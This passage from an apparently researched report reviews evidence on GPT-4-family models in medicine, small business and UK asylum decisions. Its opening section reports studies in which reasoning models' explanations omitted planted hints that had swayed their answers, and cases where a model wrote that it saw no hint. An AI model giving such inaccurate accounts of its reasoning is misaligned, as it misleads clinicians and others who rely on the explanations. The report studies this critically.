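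In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested reasoning models with more obvious hints, such as a statement of the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hint in the question, although the hint had influenced its answer.

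None of these results are about GPT-4 itself. The closest evidence comes from *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), which compared the reasoning that models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Most models wrote nearly the same reasoning both times and changed only the final attribution. GPT-4o was the one model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Faithful reasoning would produce this result, but so would making up a new justification for each answer.

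In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 medical exam questions with added hints. Each hint was a plain sentence naming one option as correct. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
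| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

A model can reasonably accept the correct answer from a user, but the problem is that the user then gets a medical argument for that answer, with no sign that the answer came from the prompt. Other researchers have used hints as ordinary as "I think the answer is A", and doctors often write such things. A doctor who types "I suspect pneumonia" may get the same diagnosis back with supporting reasons and mistake it for a second opinion.

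Some results were better. When Afolabi and colleagues repeated the test with the correct option always in position B, the newer models chose B in only 1% to 2% of the cases where it was wrong. They also took the passages that the model had quoted in its reasoning and deleted them from each question one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They see this as a sign that many stated reasons played no part in the answer, but exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one shouldn't change a sound conclusion.

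In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) give the best reply to the planted-hint studies. They argue that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They tested three small open models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed the usual test. But when they replaced the reasoning with three dots, some answers changed (up to 60% for one model). The reasoning had therefore influenced those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

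They also generated many explanations per question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was the opinion of a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting.

A doctor normally reads one explanation, not 16. If each explanation has a probability p of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, then:

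chance that at least one of 16 mentions it = 1 − (1 − p)^16

This reaches 90% when p is only about 13%, so even in the most favourable result, a single explanation could omit the hint most of the time. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But if the explanation omits the doctor's own suspicion or the patient's race, it leaves out the factor the reader most needed to know about.

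A model's stated reasoning may be more faithful on hard questions than on easy ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the answer depends on it, and that models often keep generating reasoning long after the answer is fixed. If so, doctors can learn least about the model from its explanations of easy, routine cases.

Even researchers often overlook these problems. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, a central claim depended on the chain of thought accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

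### Radiologists and three kinds of explanation

An explanation that misdescribes how the model reached its answer can still give good reasons for a diagnosis. If it points to a shadow on the left lung, a radiologist can check for it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help in practice, which is a separate question from whether they are faithful.

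Researchers recruited 101 US radiologists, who averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, for an online experiment in late 2025. Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for 20 real cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, based on a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per case. Twenty-four worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

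| Format of the advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Adherence when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

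Only the step-by-step reasoning format clearly improved on having no AI. It was also 7.2 points better than the bare answer and 9.7 points better than the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct GPT-4's errors.

The adherence figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted wrong advice about as often as those who saw a bare answer, so the reasoning doesn't seem to have helped them reject wrong advice. They also followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation, slightly more than the 90.8% they followed when the explanation was sound. If they had checked the reasoning closely, they should have followed a smaller share of the diagnoses with faulty explanations.

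Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only an answer. That one-case difference equals five points of accuracy, so it could explain up to five of the 7.2 points. The list put the correct diagnosis first in only 13 cases.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways, with conflicting results. They first used a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare answer, and 2.8 times as high as with the list. They then looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare answer and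 77.6% without AI, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

The restriction left fewer cases, and even unaided radiologists got most of them right. Spitzer and colleagues point out that the restriction also removed cases in which the advice had more effect. So the result doesn't show that the format is irrelevant. But the claim that step-by-step reasoning itself improves decisions now depends on a statistical adjustment, in an experiment with 20 cases and groups of 23 to 30 people.

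The 80.0% adherence to wrong lists is striking, but it also calls for caution because the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in only seven cases, and the figure comes from just some of those. In the rest, where the explanation was correct, adherence was 63.3%. The wrong cases also differed between formats. Some wrong diagnoses are mistakes that radiologists would make anyway, as in the Spanish experiment with family doctors, and a few such cases could have raised the figure for the list.

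A list of five diagnoses might plausibly mislead, though, by looking like all the possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues cite research from 1978 in which people looking at fault trees, diagrams of the possible causes of a failure, tended not to notice that causes were missing. Missing diagnoses can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Radiologists may simply have trusted the ranking. They rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would probably not have noticed a difference.

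### Reasoning shown after the answer

Yu and colleagues also gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five of the rare blood disease cases each. The physicians made one diagnosis alone, another after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1 (a later reasoning model, not GPT-4), and a final one after seeing the model's reasoning and analysis. Scores rose after the suggestions, mainly among physicians who were not blood specialists. Seeing the reasoning brought no significant further improvement.

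Yu and colleagues call a response biased when none of its ten suggestions is the correct diagnosis. The odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were 46 times higher with a biased response than with a good one, and 54 times higher after the physician had seen the reasoning (95% intervals of about 6 to 5,900 and about 7 to 6,900). These intervals are too wide to show how large the effect is. It is clear enough that improvement was less likely with a biased response, and seeing the reasoning did not undo this effect.

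As in the trial in Pakistan, the measure doesn't distinguish physicians who gave up a better answer from those who never knew the diagnosis, so it is weak evidence of over-reliance. The result does show that the reasoning didn't lead physicians to the diagnosis the list missed. Physicians also rated the biased responses as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the problem in time.

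The two experiments' results may differ because of timing. The radiologists saw the reasoning together with the diagnosis, while Yu's physicians saw it after they had revised their answers. Reasoning may be less useful once a doctor has made up their mind. The diseases were also different. A radiologist can check a claim about a scan against the scan, but a general physician may be unable to judge an argument about a disease they have never treated.

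### Length and confidence

People who can't check an explanation may judge it by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 members of the US public in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and the small version of GPT-4o answered trivia.

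The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants could not see. They scored both by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. For the small version of GPT-4o, the model's own probabilities scored 0.78, while the estimates of people reading its explanations scored 0.59. The explanations gave readers very little of the information in the probabilities about which answers to doubt.

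In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations from the small GPT-4o had about 95 words and short ones about 24. Across the three models, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

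The wording had a strong effect. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in an answer, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's early finding that a cautious manner can increase trust. Both may be true, because a hedge can make one answer less convincing while making the system as a whole seem more honest.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest matching an explanation's wording to the probability the model assigns to its answer, so that the model says "I am not sure" only when that probability is low. They simulated this by keeping only the ratings for explanations whose wording already matched. In this subset, people's estimates were more accurate and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. The method requires accessible, reliable probabilities, which OpenAI's models don't always provide.

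The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model. A doctor reading about a familiar disease would surely do better. The participants' situation is closer to that of a patient, or of a caseworker reading a summary of medical evidence.

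### Telling patients that AI was involved

The affected person often sees only the final text. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) studied how patients react when told who wrote that text. In late 2023 they surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Participants imagined sending a doctor a message about a prescription refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan. They then read a reply written by either physicians or GPT-3.5. The reply had a label naming AI or a human as the author, or no label, and the labels were sometimes false.

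Participants preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. On a five-point scale, they rated these replies 0.30 points higher for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. But participants were 0.13 points less satisfied when a reply was labeled as written by AI rather than by a human, regardless of who had actually written it. The seriousness of the topic made no clear difference to the effect of the label.

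A clinic that uses AI drafts therefore faces a dilemma. A label makes patients less satisfied with replies they would otherwise like better, but without one their satisfaction depends partly on a false belief. Participants reacted to unlabelled replies much as they did to replies labelled as human, which suggests they assumed a person had written them. Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and hiding it would add to the power clinicians already have over them.

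In the Duke study, disclosing that AI wrote a reply lowered its score only slightly. The study found no sign that the effects of author and label depended on each other, so they can be added. An AI reply labelled as AI would score about 0.17 points higher (0.30 − 0.13) than a physician's reply labelled as human. Even with the AI label, 78% of participants were satisfied.

However, satisfaction is a poor guide to quality. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* also found that people were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians', but their satisfaction didn't always match clinicians' ratings of the information. A patient pleased with a long, warm reply may not notice that it leaves out a warning. In the Duke survey, physicians had checked the AI's replies for accuracy beforehand.

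Disclosure may also affect what patients do. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when it was labeled "AI" or "human + AI". This distrust may lead some patients to ignore treatment they need or protect them from following wrong advice, but the label doesn't help them tell whether the advice is right.

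The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments, mostly outside medicine, that Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke ran with more than 5,000 people. They found that people trust someone less after that person admits to using AI. Their findings also suggest that trust falls even further when someone hides their AI use and is found out later. It is unclear whether this loss of trust will fade as AI use becomes more common.

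A clinic can reduce the loss of trust by changing how its doctors use AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two German experiments in which 489 and then 570 people imagined visits to an eye doctor. In the first, participants trusted the doctor's decision less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features in the images (5.00 versus 5.37 on a seven-point scale). In the second, this gap disappeared if the doctor examined the images before looking at the AI's suggestion. The type of AI support did not significantly affect people's willingness to follow the advice in either experiment.

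A doctor who judges first also has reasons of their own to give the patient. But in a US survey, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 63% of 524 adults most trusted a diagnosis the physician made alone, and 27% preferred a physician who decided first and then consulted AI.

Not everyone wants to be told when AI is used. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared AI to a plumber's tools, which are the plumber's concern rather than the customer's. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Cavalier and colleagues consider letting each patient choose, but think this would be hard to implement. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* argues that disclosure should be governed by policy rather than etiquette, and that its effect on trust over time still needs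 study.

The wording of a disclosure can also mislead. The most popular of the five statements in the Duke survey was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", and the health system was adopting it. That is accurate if the doctor wrote the message with some help, but not if the AI wrote the whole draft and the doctor only approved it. Patients also can't tell from the statement how carefully the doctor checked the draft, which matters because doctors often miss errors in such drafts.

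## Trials and evaluations in clinics, businesses and public offices

In the planted-error trial in Pakistan, physicians worked on written cases, with no patients waiting. In real work, a clinician may never open the tool, may see its advice after the patient has left for the pharmacy, or may have a manager who tracks how often staff follow it. Researchers who study a tool in use can observe all of this and measure what happens to patients. But they can't choose which advice will be wrong, so they depend on expert reviewers to identify the errors afterwards.

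The best-studied case is AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and an internship.

### A button that clinicians could ignore

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button during a visit and chose what they wanted feedback on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians did this in about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports 47% between July and September 2024, with wide differences between clinics. Neither figure measures how often clinicians followed the advice.

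Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave a 5 to 64 answers, a 4 to 21 and a 3 to 14. One case had too little documentation to judge. The team found nothing unsafe, but it noticed many cases where clinicians had not acted on correct, useful advice.

A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 records for Agweyu and colleagues and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), including 37 that raised major safety concerns. Reviewers in the first audit had found no harmful answers among 99. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of that result would be about one in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards. For major concerns alone, the chance of finding none would be about 8%, so the first audit may have been too small to include one.

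The panel also found that 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. When the advice could have reduced a risk in the original notes, clinicians used it to do so in only 22% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

That conclusion may be too strong. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, many turned out to be judgement calls. In most, the model had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians who changed nothing in such cases would appear to have followed harmful advice, while those who changed nothing after good advice would appear to have ignored it. In 62% of the reviewed visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool, so a habit of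 leaving notes alone could explain much of both figures. But in at least one case, a clinician did follow a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

### How the second version interrupts

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. Whenever a clinician fills in one of the main fields (the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications) and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o without the patient's name or other identifiers. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

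| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first considered running the check when a patient was sent to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to withdraw it.

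Deciding when to show a red alert was harder. If too many alerts appear, clinicians stop reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. Penda set the thresholds in the prompt by describing each colour and giving examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always deserved a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red at first. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much longer notes than the clinics were used to, so Penda relaxed the rule. Its engineers also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next, unfinished section and produced another alert.

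A more lenient threshold for flagging errors can prevent more of them, even though it flags fewer. In an invented example, a strict prompt flags 90 of every 100 errors, but the clinicians are tired of alerts and correct only a fifth of those, or 18. A lenient prompt flags 60, and they correct half, or 30. The lenient prompt leaves some patients worse off because errors in their care no longer trigger an alert, and these patients have no say in the threshold.

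### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the new version from January to April 2025, when Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. They report 39,849 visits, but the two groups in their tables add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

The results below cover March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates in the last two columns are calculated from the published figures. One fewer treatment error per 13.9 visits is a drop of 1/13.9, or 7.2 percentage points. Since this is a 12.7% relative reduction, the original rate was 7.2/0.127, or about 57%.

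| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Implied rate without the tool | Implied rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

The panel judged that about half of the visits still contained a treatment error when clinicians had the tool. However, physicians who rated the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether it contained an error.

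The physicians also rated the notes rather than the care itself. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and clinicians who had it wrote more, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded. Fuller notes could explain the large drop in history-taking errors, but they less easily explain why wrong diagnoses and inappropriate medications also became less common.

The improvement depended heavily on management. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, so Penda could compare alerts in the two groups. At the start, both groups ended 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert. Penda then coached clinicians individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'.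 The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

Clinicians remained free to reject the advice, but a manager was now counting how often they did. The target rewarded clinicians for clearing red alerts, whether or not the alerts were right. The panel found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, but also in 34% of those that ended with a green tick, so a clinician who took the tick to mean that the treatment was safe would often be wrong.

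Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits whose first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. When called about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, and none described harm caused by the tool's advice. One report concerned an infant with fever and low oxygen who died after the tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the pop-ups were not yet reliably visible. In the group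 without the tool, a young adult with chest pain also died after the software had produced red alerts but did not display them.

OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten worked at Penda. Hiding the groups from the raters limits how much these ties could have influenced the ratings, but an independent test was still needed.

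### A trial that counted treatment failures

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran that test between April and July 2025 and reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as failures.

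Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. In the raw counts, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, they were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two figures can show opposite effects because the groups had different mixes of clinics. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures in both clinics, but most patients in the tool group attend the clinic where failures are more common.

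| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because it was used more in clinic A. Adjustment compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

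The trial had imbalances of this kind because the researchers randomised clinicians, not patients. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which supports the adjusted figure. The benefit is still uncertain because the interval includes no effect. It corresponds to a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

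The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to confirm a smaller reduction. Mateen, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The same article describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This description omits that slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

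Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes. Their diagnoses and treatment plans had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating from reviewers. But the researchers found no difference in correct antibiotic use or the treatment of high blood pressure, and patients were equally satisfied.

Better notes may have led to little measurable benefit because most primary care patients recover anyway. The comparison may also have been too favourable to the clinicians without the tool. Penda's earlier rollout ended four days before the trial began, so some of them had probably used AI Consult that spring and may have kept what they learned. The researchers added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas Penda's managers had pressed clinicians to follow it during the earlier study.

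The trial was more independent than the 2025 study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### Red alerts that clinicians did not fully follow

The trial's most direct evidence on reliance comes from a review of 1,000 red alerts by six Kenyan family physicians. They judged whether the advice was safe, whether the clinician had followed it and whether that decision was justified. They rated 918 (92%) as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

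Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, and the panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. The flow diagram by Agweyu and colleagues shows where those decisions were.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Justified | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

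Clinicians acted at least partly on more than three quarters of the alerts, and most of the decisions that the panel criticised were partial responses. For example, if an alert recommended a test, a different drug and a follow-up visit, a clinician might change only the drug. Nearly all of the 716 unjustified decisions were cases of under-reliance, since over-reliance could account for at most 42 of them even if clinicians had accepted every unsafe recommendation.

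In the planted-error trial, however, flawed advice clearly made physicians less accurate. The experiments and the clinics differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

One difference between the studies is how often the advice was wrong. The experimenters put errors into half of the recommendations, while the panel found about 4% of the red alerts unsafe. This difference can make the same behaviour look like too much distrust in one study and too much trust in the other. Clinicians who reject a third of all advice, right or wrong, would make 33 under-reliance mistakes and no over-reliance mistakes in 100 cases where the advice is always right. If half of the advice were wrong, they would make about 17 under-reliance mistakes and 33 over-reliance mistakes.

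Effort may also affect whether clinicians follow the model's advice. A physician with a blank answer sheet can save work by adopting the model's diagnosis. At Penda, the clinician has already written a plan when the alert appears, so the easiest response is to leave the plan unchanged. Following the advice may mean another examination or a difficult conversation while other patients wait. One clinical officer told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

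Some of the clinicians probably also had good reasons that the panel could not see in the notes. In the 2025 study, one complained that the tool showed red for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Others said that it recommended drugs or treatment that their clinics could not provide. A patient might refuse a test because of its cost. The panel's 71.6% therefore probably overstates how often clinicians were wrong, although these reasons are unlikely to explain most of it.

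The most important difference may be that red alerts are a poor place to look for over-reliance. A red alert appears when the model flags a problem in what the clinician has written. If the model misses the clinician's error or makes the same one, the screen shows a green tick, and the panel did not review a sample of those. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in cases marked with a green tick, which shows that the model missed many errors but not whether the ticks made clinicians less careful. Testing that would require comparing how often clinicians recheck a decision with and without a tick.

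### What patients agreed to

Patients never saw AI Consult's screen. Before the consultation, researchers told patients in the trial that an AI tool would assist clinicians, and the patients gave written consent. They did not know whether their own clinician had the tool. Parents or guardians consented for children. The researchers also sought written consent from the clinical officers and left out 570 patients whose officers had not given it.

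The 2025 study relied on Penda's general consent form, which covers research on patients' records and follow-up calls. The ethics committee required no further consent because Penda was introducing the tool anyway and the study used information that Penda routinely collected. About 78% of the eligible visits involved patients who had agreed to the form. The study excluded the other visits, but the clinicians at those visits may still have had the tool, since Penda switched it on for particular clinicians rather than particular patients.

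Armitage's proposal that patients should be able to refuse the model and still receive treatment would be hard to apply here. A clinic would need to turn off the checks for that visit or send the patient to another clinician. It would also have to explain that refusing could remove a safeguard. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit, so it did not settle whether patients could refuse it.

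### Business advice that helped some owners and hurt others

The Penda studies mostly measure whether clinicians followed one recommendation, but business owners who ask for advice often receive several and have to choose. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested this with 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from fast-food restaurants to poultry farms. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp as often as they liked, and the other half received a standard business guide.

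Owners reported their revenue and profits before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began. The researchers found no clear average effect, but they had planned in advance to compare businesses that started above and below the median. The stronger businesses did about 15% better than similar businesses without the assistant, and the weaker ones did about 8% worse. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that the stronger businesses "may have benefited" by over 15%.

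The study compared each group with similar businesses that did not have the assistant. Weak businesses often recover a little and strong ones often slip back, but this would have happened in the comparison businesses too, so it can't explain the result.

Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in the chat messages and in what owners said they had changed. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and the two groups chose different ones to follow. Weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and spend more on advertising. Stronger owners more often chose changes specific to their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

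Advice that sounds sensible, such as cutting prices, can do damage. Suppose a shop buys bread for 50 shillings, sells it for 60 and sells 100 loaves a day, for a profit of 1,000 shillings. If it cuts the price to 55, it has to sell 200 loaves to make the same profit. Even if sales rise by half, profit falls to 750. An owner who knows the local customers and margins can reject the suggestion, but a less experienced owner may follow it because it is familiar and easy to carry out.

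This explanation is plausible but less well supported than the difference in results. The researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, but owners chose which suggestions to follow, and the researchers described the text analysis as exploratory. Weaker owners may also have had less money to carry out the better ideas.

The result is relevant to unequal treatment because the gap between the two groups could widen without GPT-4 giving them different advice. A counterfactual audit of the assistant's answers would have found nothing wrong. The result also makes over-reliance harder to judge. Cutting prices is right for only some shops, so whether an owner relied too much on the assistant depends on facts about the shop that the assistant may never have received.

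### Summaries of asylum interviews

In the UK, the Home Office has tested a tool that summarises interviews with people seeking asylum. Decision-makers use the interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, to judge whether applicants need protection. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), staff in the pilots could not base a decision on the summary alone.

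The Home Office did not name the model in its evaluation. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that officials built the tool on GPT-4, while the campaign group Open Rights Group, in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which belongs to the GPT-4 family.

In two pilots in 2024, decision-makers with summaries logged 334 cases and a comparison group logged 95. Those with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. This was a 32% saving, which implies that review time fell from about 72 minutes to 49. A check of a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups, but the Home Office does not report the sample size or the results.

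Technical specialists read every summary before decision-makers could use it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilots therefore tested only summaries that had passed this check, and the 23-minute figure excludes the time specialists spent checking. If the Home Office stopped checking summaries, about 90 of every 1,000 applicants would have a flawed one in their file. If decision-makers missed flaws as often as the doctors who reviewed draft replies to patients, they would miss about 60 of these. They might do better because they also have the transcript, but the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from.

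The Home Office reports that 23% of users, six of the 26 who answered its survey, were not fully confident in the summaries. None of the 11 people interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence against over-reliance because people are often unaware of what influences them. The time saved also casts some doubt on their answers. Decision-makers who spend a third less time on a transcript may be finding their place in it faster or reading it less carefully, and the evaluation can't show which.

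The evidence on nationality is even more limited. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but had too few cases to test other groups properly. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows whether the flawed summaries were concentrated among particular nationalities, languages or complex cases. Interviews held through an interpreter might well be harder to summarise, and the 9% average would not show this.

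The evaluation does not mention telling applicants about the summaries. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports a legal opinion that the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. Open Rights Group expects the opinion to help applicants who believe AI played a part in their case, but applicants who don't know about the summaries have no reason to check them for omissions.

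Outsiders can't easily check the evaluation either. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold further information about the evaluation, partly because that information concerned the development of government policy.

The tool has nevertheless moved towards general use. The Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament on 20 April 2026 that it was not yet in operational use (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). Open Rights Group says it was rolled out that month. A second tool, which searches the government's information about applicants' home countries, had been in full use since July 2025. It saved an average of 37 minutes per case in its pilot.

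### Rare harms and small groups

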